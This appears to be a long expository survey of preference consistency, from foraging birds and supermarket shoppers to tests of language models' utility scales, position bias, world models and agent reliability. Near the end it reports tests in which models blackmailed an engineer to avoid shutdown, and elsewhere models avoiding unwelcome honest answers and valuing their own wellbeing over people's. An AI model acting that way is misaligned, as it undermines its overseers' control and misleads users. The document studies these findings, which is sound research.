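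The bird's choices are transitive if we describe it as ranking whole plans, such as "A today, then C tomorrow if I'm hungry", and always picking the available plan with the best chance of survival. An observer who recorded only which site the bird visited would see a circle and might wrongly conclude that it was making mistakes. This description can also be tested, because it implies that the circle will vanish if all three sites are available on the second day. The bird's chance of survival is then 96% if it starts at A, 95% at C and 89% at B, whichever two sites it can choose between on the first day.

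Houston and colleagues suspected that such patterns are common in nature. It is harder to say whether real animals gain or lose from their inconsistencies. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* leaves it to future research to find out whether the biases seen in captive monkeys also occur in the wild and affect fitness there.

Failing to reason transitively can be dangerous. Males of the African fish *Astatotilapia burtoni* watch rivals fight in pairs and work out who ranks above whom, even among rivals they have never seen fight each other. A male that couldn't do this might attack a much stronger fish.

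### Noisy choices

A better description removes the inconsistency in the apple and bird examples. *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) examines an inconsistency that remains even with a better description. Participants watched successive pairs of bars on a screen, then said which side had the higher bars on average. In one experiment, the bars represented two job candidates' scores for intelligence, motivation and experience, all equally important.

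Tsetsos and colleagues propose that when people compare two candidates on a quality, they partly discount the lower score. Suppose that on three qualities, candidate A scores 30, 20 and 10, candidate B scores 20, 10 and 30, and candidate C scores 10, 30 and 20. All three total 60. But if we halve the lower score in each comparison, A beats B by 55 to 45, because A is ahead on two of the three qualities. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A.

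Discounting can help people who add up the scores accurately but then make random errors while holding the totals in mind. Suppose the better candidate scores 30, 30 and 10, for a total of 70, and the other scores 20 on everything, for a total of 60. If the errors in comparing the totals have a standard deviation of 20 points, people will choose correctly 69% of the time. Halving the lower score on each quality changes the totals to 65 and 40, and people then choose correctly 89% of the time. But if the better candidate scores 40, 15 and 15, discounting narrows the gap from 10 points to 5, and people choose correctly only 60% of the time. Discounting therefore helps when the better candidate is usually ahead on most of the qualities.

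In line with this explanation, participants who seemed to have more of this late noise also seemed to discount more. Tsetsos and colleagues estimated both quantities from the same choices, but they checked with simulated data that their estimation method did not produce the correlation.

It is less certain how many people really had circular preferences. In the experiment with job candidates, 11 of 21 participants did by the usual test, which counts someone's preferences as circular if they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time. But people can meet this criterion while having a transitive ranking at every moment, if their ranking keeps changing. Someone who ranks the candidates A-B-C on a third of occasions, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest will make each of those choices two-thirds of the time.

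A stricter test allows for this. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a circle, so if a person switches between such rankings, the three proportions can't add up to more than 2. Only three participants exceeded that limit. Tsetsos and colleagues consider the test too conservative for their data. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober had earlier argued, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, that there was a lack of unambiguous evidence for intransitive individuals. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model within a Fechnerian and random utility* (2017) connects the discounting model to probabilistic models of transitive preference.

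Gustafsson's rule doesn't let us make the choices transitive by treating "A shown next to B" and "A shown next to C" as different options, because the participants earned their bonus for accuracy and had no reason to care which candidates appeared together. If every pairing counted as a new option, no set of choices between pairs could violate transitivity. It is better to accept that the choices are inconsistent, but that the procedure behind them may still be the best one for a noisy brain, as Thorstad argues about limited agents in general. These participants also lost nothing by choosing in circles, because the three candidates in each circle were equally good.

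### What shoppers waste

Supermarket records show how inconsistent people are outside experiments. Suppose coffee costs $3 and cereal $2 in May, and a shopper buys five packs of coffee and four of cereal for $23. In June the prices are swapped, and she buys four of coffee and five of cereal, again for $23. In each month, she could have bought the other month's basket for $22, so her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other. This violates the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which holds whenever a single stable utility function can explain the purchases.

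A trader could buy each basket in the month when it costs $22 and sell it to her in the other month for $23. He would make $2 from her total spending of $46, or about 4%. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum) calculates this percentage for the food purchases of 494 American households over two years. It reports inconsistent purchases in 396 households, but the amount a trader could extract averaged only about 6% of spending, or $12.80 in a typical month. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) also defends the extractable amount as a measure of how far someone departs from maximising utility.

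The shopper may be wasting money even without the fictional trader. If her tastes are stable, she must like one of the two baskets at least as much as the other. In the month she bought the other basket, she paid a dollar extra for something she liked no better. An older index counts only the smallest overpayment in each circle, and by that measure the households' violations came to between 2% and 3% of spending.

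Even these small amounts may reflect errors in the recorded prices. The records gave shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons, and Echenique and colleagues found that price errors of that size could explain every violation. The test is also easy to pass. When they simulated households that divided their food budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 violated the axiom. A shopper could therefore look consistent without having any stable preferences, so we can't tell from the data how coherent these households were. The data do suggest that any incoherence cost them little at the supermarket.

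### Consistency and wealth

The best evidence that inconsistent people do worse comes from the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 adults 25 problems in which they divided points between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, so one problem might offer 60 points in the first, 90 in the second, or some mixture. The researchers scored each person's consistency by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every violation of the axiom.

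Younger people and people with more education or higher incomes were more consistent. When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, the household had 15–19% more wealth. Choi and colleagues controlled for current income, education, occupation and family structure, and the result hardly changed when they added measures related to people's preferences, beliefs and constraints.

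This large difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency is unrelated to success, but it does not show that inconsistency made anyone poorer. Choi and colleagues interpret their score as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. If they are right, people with less of this ability are both less consistent and less wealthy, and making them more consistent without improving their judgement might not make them richer.

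Wealth could also make people more consistent, since people with more money to manage may get more practice. *The Market* (List and Millimet, 2004) found considerable evidence that taking part in markets makes people more rational. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train a randomly chosen group of people to be more consistent and compare their wealth with that of an untrained group years later.

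A high score doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Suppose a participant puts all her points in the first account every time. She gets a perfect score, because her choices maximise the number of points in that account. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so when she could have 60 points in the first or 90 in the second, she gives up 30 points for no benefit. Her rule is simple and her choices are coherent, but she would earn more on average if she always chose whichever account offered more points.

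## How consistent the choices of AI systems are

People get bored during long consistency tests and remember their earlier answers. Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier questions and answers don't affect the next one. They can therefore test AI systems for circular preferences far more thoroughly than they can test people.

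### Measuring a model's preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the method that most later studies follow or criticise. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only a one-letter answer. They usually asked each question ten times, swapping the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones, mainly pairs that seemed close in value.

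The next step is to fit a utility scale to the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for answers that vary. The model should then choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The researchers then check whether the scale also predicts choices that they left out of the fitting. It would do this badly if the preferences were random or full of circles.

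They also count cycles directly, by taking three outcomes at a time and checking whether the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, or the reverse. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Finally, they vary features that shouldn't matter, such as labels or wording, and check whether the scale changes.

### How the order of options can create or hide a cycle

Many models favour the option listed first, or the one listed second. This position bias can make a count of cycles too high or too low. Suppose two models each add 1.5 points to the option listed first. One has a proper ranking, with a horse worth 3 points, a kayak 2 and a parrot 1. The other has circular preferences, favouring the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the parrot, and the parrot over the horse, each by 1 point.

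| Options in the order listed | Choice of the model with a ranking | Choice of the model with circular preferences |
|---|---|---|
| horse, kayak | horse | horse |
| kayak, parrot | kayak | kayak |
| horse, parrot | horse | horse |
| kayak, horse | kayak | kayak |
| parrot, kayak | parrot | parrot |
| parrot, horse | horse | parrot |

Both models look transitive if a researcher lists the options alphabetically, as in the first three rows. If she reverses the order, the model with a ranking produces a cycle, but the model with circular preferences still looks transitive.

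Averaging the choices over both orders removes the false cycle. The first model then splits evenly on two pairs and always takes the horse over the parrot. But the second model splits evenly on all three pairs, so it seems indifferent between all three options. To find its cycle, the researcher has to know how strongly it leans in each order. It leans towards the horse by 2.5 points when the horse comes before the kayak, and towards the kayak by 0.5 points when the kayak comes first. Its real preference is the average, which is 1 point in favour of the horse.

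### Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge had more decisive preferences, and a utility scale predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The stronger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, such as the chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election.

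The scale for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the questions. These comparisons show that average utilities are stable, but individual answers may still vary.

GPT-4o showed position bias in close comparisons. Between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues think that models have learned to answer "always A" or "always B" to express indifference. Their evidence is that averaging over both orders makes the fitted scales predict much better. This may be right, but a simple bias towards "A" would produce the same answers, because it would decide only the close comparisons. Averaging would then improve the predictions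 too.

We also can't tell from a forced choice whether a model is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Someone who can't compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album will still name one if those are the only permitted answers. Growing decisiveness, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness, could therefore occur without it.

### Doubts about stability

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent. They also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, varying only whether the answer scale started at "very important" or "not at all important" and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.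 A researcher who used a single format could easily mistake its effect for a cultural value.

Both sets of results can be true, since averaging answers over many formats can give a stable scale even if each format shifts the answers. But users normally ask a model a question once, in one format, so they get an unaveraged answer.

A model's answers can also conflict when they are amounts of money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for something. If the model puts a lamp at £30 and a chair at £50, it should also estimate that the person would pay £20 to exchange the lamp for the chair. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. This matters for a travel assistant, which needs to estimate how much saving an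 hour is worth to its employer, not just whether she would like to save one.

How consistent a model appears also depends on the test. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) gave Llama models five sets of gambles in six question formats. Like the job-candidate experiment, it tested whether majority choices formed a circle and whether a mixture of transitive rankings could explain the choices. The models failed the second test more often. For example, a model might always pick A over B and B over C, but pick C over A one time in ten. It passes the first test because it usually picks A over C. It fails the second because every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, so the model would never pick C over A.

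### Models that have to do the task they choose

Answers to most of these questions have no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One set of tasks had 200 questions in the style of the website Quora, and the other had 180 professional assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work.

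The models had clear preferences, many of which were similar across companies. They tended to choose the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products.

On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between cycles and a general index of intelligence. But each model saw each pair only once, in a random order, so a model that always picked the first option would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, whatever it preferred. Some models came close to doing this. On the professional tasks, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks were 257 to 1.

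When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on the Quora questions was −0.60. This result was less certain than before, because the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could easily be due to chance with 14 models. On the professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models weakened to −0.25, which could also easily be due to chance.

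Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because circular choices are incoherent whether position bias or conflicting preferences cause them. That is a fair point for anyone who has to rely on the choices. It's less helpful for finding out whether capable models have more coherent values, since cycles would become rarer even if only position bias faded. The Quora results suggest that something else changes too, but the professional tasks provide little support for this.

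### Choosing between investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how content and presentation differ. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer immediately with a letter. For the seven models whose weights are public, the researchers could read the internal scores that determine the probability of each answer. This let them measure how strongly a model leaned towards an option and cancel out position bias, as in the example of the horse and the kayak.

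They scored each model from 0 to 1 on several tests:

| What the test requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Choose equally often between two identical portfolios | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

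The models did very well on the first two tests, which concern the content of the options, but most did badly on the other two, which concern features that should make no difference. Given two identical portfolios, seven of the 12 models picked one position more than 99% of the time on average. Gemma 4 had the lowest score on the last test, which corresponds to the odds between two portfolios changing by a factor of about 15 when a third that nobody should want is added. The condition this test checks is stricter than the one Sen's dinner guest violated, since the odds can change a great deal without reversing the ranking. It's also different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.

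Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows position bias between portfolios that differ, although they argue that the bias appears only between identical ones and so has no economic consequence. When one portfolio was better in both return and risk, the seven open models never chose the same position in both orders. When one had a higher return but more risk, they did so 14% of the time, and this rose to 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good by the models' own estimated standards. A model that chooses by position in these close cases still gets a portfolio it rates nearly as highly as the other. But a fund company that knew which position a model favoured could list its own fund there and win many of these choices.

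Wording also mattered. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's risk aversion from its choices. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was 0.0091 with the standard wording and 0.0002 when a compact list replaced the sentences. The first estimate implies that the model should favour a portfolio with an 8% return and a standard deviation of 10% over one with 12% and 30%, while the second implies the reverse. Its choices were almost perfectly transitive in both formats, so its ranking was largely consistent within each format but changed with the layout of the question.

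Counting the cycles in an agent's choices within one format reveals little about whether it chooses consistently across contexts. An agent can pass every test of the axioms and still make conflicting decisions over a week because its instructions arrive in different forms.

### Answers with and without reasoning

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models with reasoning switched on satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. They consider it unsound to use models without reasoning in economic settings, because such models often fail even basic requirements.

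This seems to conflict with Buchanan and Foster, whose models scored well on transitivity without reasoning, but the tests were different. Buchanan and Foster described every option with two numbers and corrected for position, which made it easy to apply a single scale. Tak and colleagues used a wider set of questions, only some of which stated a goal. Their result fits Thorstad's view that incoherence often comes from a lack of resources, since a model that can work out the value of each option doesn't need a shortcut.

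With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B nearly always took a gamble when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and refused when it was lower. It also strongly preferred a bet with known 50% odds to one with unknown odds, much like people who face Ellsberg's urn. One such choice is compatible with coherent credences, because the model may expect the unknown odds to be worse than 50%. The choices would be incoherent if the model also preferred the known odds when betting on the opposite result.

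The same model almost stopped gambling when a prompt told it to be afraid, though emotional prompts lowered its score on the axioms only modestly. A test of the axioms would largely miss this change of preferences too. It is debatable whether the change counts as inconsistency, since the model may reasonably have treated the prompt as an instruction to be cautious.

Reasoning may not remove position bias. Wang and colleagues found that the bias was on average less than half as strong in models that reason. But when Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain themselves before choosing, the bias got stronger in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, their estimates imply that the chance of picking the first of two equally good portfolios rose from about 54% to 93%. These models normally answer immediately, so reasoning may help mainly when developers have trained a model to do it.

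### Trades and losses

No model lost anything in these experiments for being inconsistent. A literature search found no study that offered language models a series of trades and measured their losses, though one may exist. Several works come close. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes an experiment that has a model choose between pairs of resources, counts the cycles in its choices, and asks whether the model would change its preferences to remove a cycle. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that models give, for instance when a model gives the same event different probabilities under two descriptions. It records only whether a sure loss is possible, not its size, because raising the stakes can make the loss arbitrarily large. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) notes that Isaiah Andrews and a co-author, Sarkar, also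 calculated Dutch books against language models, but only as a measurement.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) limits an agent's bets to the money it has. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain on Friday and a 50% chance that Thursday will be cloudy. It would put the chance of rain on Friday at 80% after a cloudy Thursday and 60% after a clear one. Together, the Thursday forecast and these two conditional forecasts imply a 70% chance of rain on Friday, which differs from the model's 60% by a gap, D, of 0.1. A bookmaker who trades with the model before and after Thursday can guarantee a gain of at most D/(1 + D) of the model's money, or about 9%, whatever the weather.

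This shows what an inconsistent model could lose if it accepted every trade at its own prices. A real model might refuse, notice the pattern, or give different prices the second time. In the experiments on people who reversed their preferences, most became more consistent after a few losses, which suggests that this matters.

### From answers to actions

A utility scale that predicts a model's answers may not predict its behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

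*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that scales fitted to seven models' choices predicted an average of 94% of their new choices between pairs of religions, animals, countries or policies. Wang and colleagues then tried to use these preferences as incentives to make the models work harder, but found no reliable effect. A person who badly wanted something would normally make some effort to get it, so predicting the models' choices accurately doesn't establish that they want anything in that sense.

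Consistent choices don't establish that a model contains a utility scale and uses it. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it read the outcome's description. In larger models, these formulas did almost as well as the scale fitted to the choices. The activity therefore contains information about utility, but it also represents what the outcome is. A formula could detect that one description is about a disaster and another about a gift, even if the model never puts the two on a common scale. To show that the model uses such a scale, researchers would have to alter the relevant activity and check whether the model's choices change to match.

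### Consistent preferences for bad things

The more consistent a model's preferences are, the more their content matters. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Khan and colleagues' objection about indifference applies to these exchange rates, since they come from forced choices. But even if the model really had these preferences, they would not violate the axioms.

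In a less dramatic example that affects ordinary users, Wang and colleagues report that all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. A model could be perfectly consistent in avoiding such questions, and this would make it a worse adviser.

Developers can also train a model to be consistent about almost any attitude. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly indifferent to risk and another to dislike it. Both copies matched their targets closely on new portfolios, and both almost stopped favouring one of two identical options. The first copy would serve an investor about to retire poorly, however coherent its choices.

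## Whether AI systems stay reliable when conditions change

In the consistency tests, models chose between options in a familiar form, so the tests don't show whether a system that has learned good rules for familiar cases will still succeed when the cases change. Researchers can test this by changing the conditions, and can sometimes look inside the system to see why it fails.

### Subtraction by rules of thumb

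A child who has learned column subtraction can subtract numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a general method like this in four language models released from 2021 to 2024. They found a large collection of narrow rules instead.

Most of the rules belonged to single neurons, which are numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer. In Llama 3 8B, the model studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, did nearly all the computation for a given operation. One of these neurons becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68. Suppose a second neuron favours answers that end in 8 and a third favours answers from 130 to 165. Only 158 gets support from all three,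 so the model answers correctly although no single neuron does the subtraction.

To check whether such rules produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applied to, and usually by less on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because several unrelated rules support each answer.

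This redundancy makes the method fairly sturdy, but unlike column subtraction, it still fails on some ordinary problems. The failures didn't come from a shortage of rules, since the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than the problems it got right. But the neurons for the problems it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

These models read each number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama 3 8B) as a single symbol, so they couldn't easily work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues note that models might calculate differently if they read digits separately. Their finding shows that a collection of heuristics can look like a general skill, but we can't assume that current models do arithmetic this way.

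### The taxi model's map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The directions listed a start, a destination and a series of turns, but the models never saw a map. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and almost all its turns were legal.

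A model's legal turns are weak evidence that it has learned the street map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and ends only when the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it uses no information about the board.

The researchers therefore tested whether a model treated equivalent situations alike. If two trips have reached the same corner and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and a model trained on random wandering around the city scored 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from the second model's routes, it included nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations.

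The models also had trouble with detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's chosen turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, it completed only 66% of its trips legally. When they replaced 10%, it completed 6%. The model trained on wandering did much better, but it completed only about half of its trips with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

Language models trained on ordinary text showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle in a set. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency.

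### A good map used badly

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the model trained on random wandering after all. For 99.6% of corners, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time. They could also recover where 89% of legal moves would lead. When they changed the activity to represent a different corner, the model usually made the turn that suited the new corner, so it was using the map to navigate.

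Most of the illegal turns happened because the model misidentified its current corner. It represents thousands of corners with overlapping patterns of activity. If the pattern for the true corner is weak, the pattern for another corner can override it, and the model may then choose a turn that exists only at that other corner. This tended to happen when a trip was already long and the destination was still far away, a combination that was very rare in training. Training trips started a median of nine moves from their destination, compared with 32 in one of the tests.

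When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the true corner, success on their detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and the share of ordinary test trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This did not change the model's map, so the model had been using the map less reliably than it could have.

Many of the model's mistakes are harmless because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns. If the model confuses two intersections where a driver can go north or east, its next turn will still be legal. This kind of grouping prevents some mistakes from leading to illegal turns here, although Vafa and colleagues criticised it in 2025 as a sign of shallow learning.

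The new study also changes how to interpret the earlier consistency test. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of trips that ended at the same corner. The model had located itself correctly at the end of both trips in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came from the difficult routes that followed. Contradictory behaviour therefore doesn't prove that an agent's picture of the world is contradictory.

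The original criticism holds up much better for the models trained on shortest routes. Using the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of corners in one model and 17% in another. These two models had learned to produce good routes without learning much of the city, and they almost never passed the detour test.

The difference between the models supports the theorems that link success in changed environments to knowledge of the world. But Richens and Everitt's proof that an accurate model is enough to keep regret low doesn't cover an agent that loses track of where it is in the model. A smaller network trained on random wandering had a map about as good as the larger one's and completed 78% of the detour trips, because it lost track of its position less often.

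### Opponents who look for weaknesses

A random change is unlikely to expose a system's weakest point, but an opponent can search for it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. The researchers trained other programs solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it, even when KataGo had enough search time to play at a superhuman level.

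The attackers weren't good at Go in general. KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attackers, but the attackers beat KataGo. No single number for playing strength can predict all three results, just as no utility scale fits circular preferences. Human experts also learned one of the attackers' strategies and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

Attackers beat the Go program KataGo by finding positions that it misjudged, even though Go seems like a good setting for learning to resist attacks, since every opponent is trying to win. KataGo learned largely by playing against itself, so it may rarely have met positions that only a very odd opponent would create. Inconsistent preferences didn't cause its defeats, because it had one clear goal in every game.

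Defences have had limited success. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the main weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained specifically against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites an announcement that KataGo should now be "partially resistant" to cyclic groups (stones that form a closed ring). A player who depends on the program still needs to know how an opponent could exploit the remaining weakness.

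### Success on one run and on every run

An AI agent can fail at a task it has just completed, even if nothing has changed. If it succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding on all eight runs is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call success on all of k runs pass^k, and success on at least one of them pass@k.

The 43% figure assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. Agents with the same average can differ greatly:

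| Agent | One run | All eight runs | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | nearly 100% |
| Always succeeds on 80 tasks in 100, and half the time on the other 20 | 90% | 80% | 99.9% |
| Always succeeds on 90 tasks in 100, and never on the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A programmer who can test each result and discard the failures should prefer the first agent, because a second or third attempt nearly always works. An airline whose agent issues refunds might prefer the third agent, because the airline can't easily take back a wrong payment, but its staff can learn which ten tasks to do themselves.

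Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this kind of consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. The three agents in the table score 0.64, 0.8 and 1. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

The researchers tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, the most recent including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents did 165 research and office tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, with randomness turned down as far as its settings allowed. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail.

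Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gain was moderate on the airline tasks and close to zero on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

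Most models coped well when a tool failed or a database returned its columns in a new order. Rewording a request caused more trouble, although the newest models generally did somewhat better. Surprisingly, a model can recover from a broken tool and then fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", even though the two requests are the same to the customer.

An unreliable agent is less of a problem if it can predict when it is likely to fail. The newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. But an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which tasks to check. The newer models were also better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but not noticeably better on GAIA.

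The overall score depends on some debatable choices. Two-ninths of it reflects whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. An auditor may care about that, but a travel assistant does no harm by checking trains and flights in a different order each day. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and other set-ups might give different results. The low consistency of the outcomes is harder to dismiss, because it concerns whether the agent did the job.

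### Random and systematic errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether models fail at random or in the same way each time. They divide a model's error into squared bias and variance, as statisticians do with forecasting methods, and measure the variance by giving the same model the same task many times. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". "Random share" is a less confusing name, because "incoherence" can also mean violating the axioms of expected utility, which this share doesn't measure.

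Suppose an agent completes a pass-or-fail task with probability p. Its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). The random share is therefore

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

The three agents in the table fail equally often, but the random share of their total error across all tasks is 90%, 50% and 0%, respectively. The first fails unpredictably, while the third fails in the same places every time.

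Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. In every setting, the random share was larger when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate as the short ones but had a larger random share.

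As the Qwen3 models got larger, the random share of their error fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. They made fewer errors on both kinds of question. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these networks got closer to the lowest point on average, but a larger share of their remaining error was random.

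A rising random share doesn't necessarily mean that a model is becoming less reliable. A small model that always fails a hard task has a random share of zero. If a larger model succeeds half the time, its random share is 50%, but it is the better model. Some of the increase on hard questions may come from models that have only partly mastered them. Partial mastery can't explain the difference between long and short answers, which had similar accuracy.

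Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and are less likely to look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mainly from tasks with known right answers, where they think training rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models become more capable. A model that had learned to please its graders perfectly would have no random error, but it might still serve its users badly.

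Random errors are easier to reduce when an agent can try again. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth but doesn't change the bias. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced the random share of their errors in most cases. But averaging can't correct an action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or paying a refund.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

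Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need its good behaviour to carry over to new ones. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this kind of behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
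|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more explanation of the reasons for good conduct | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

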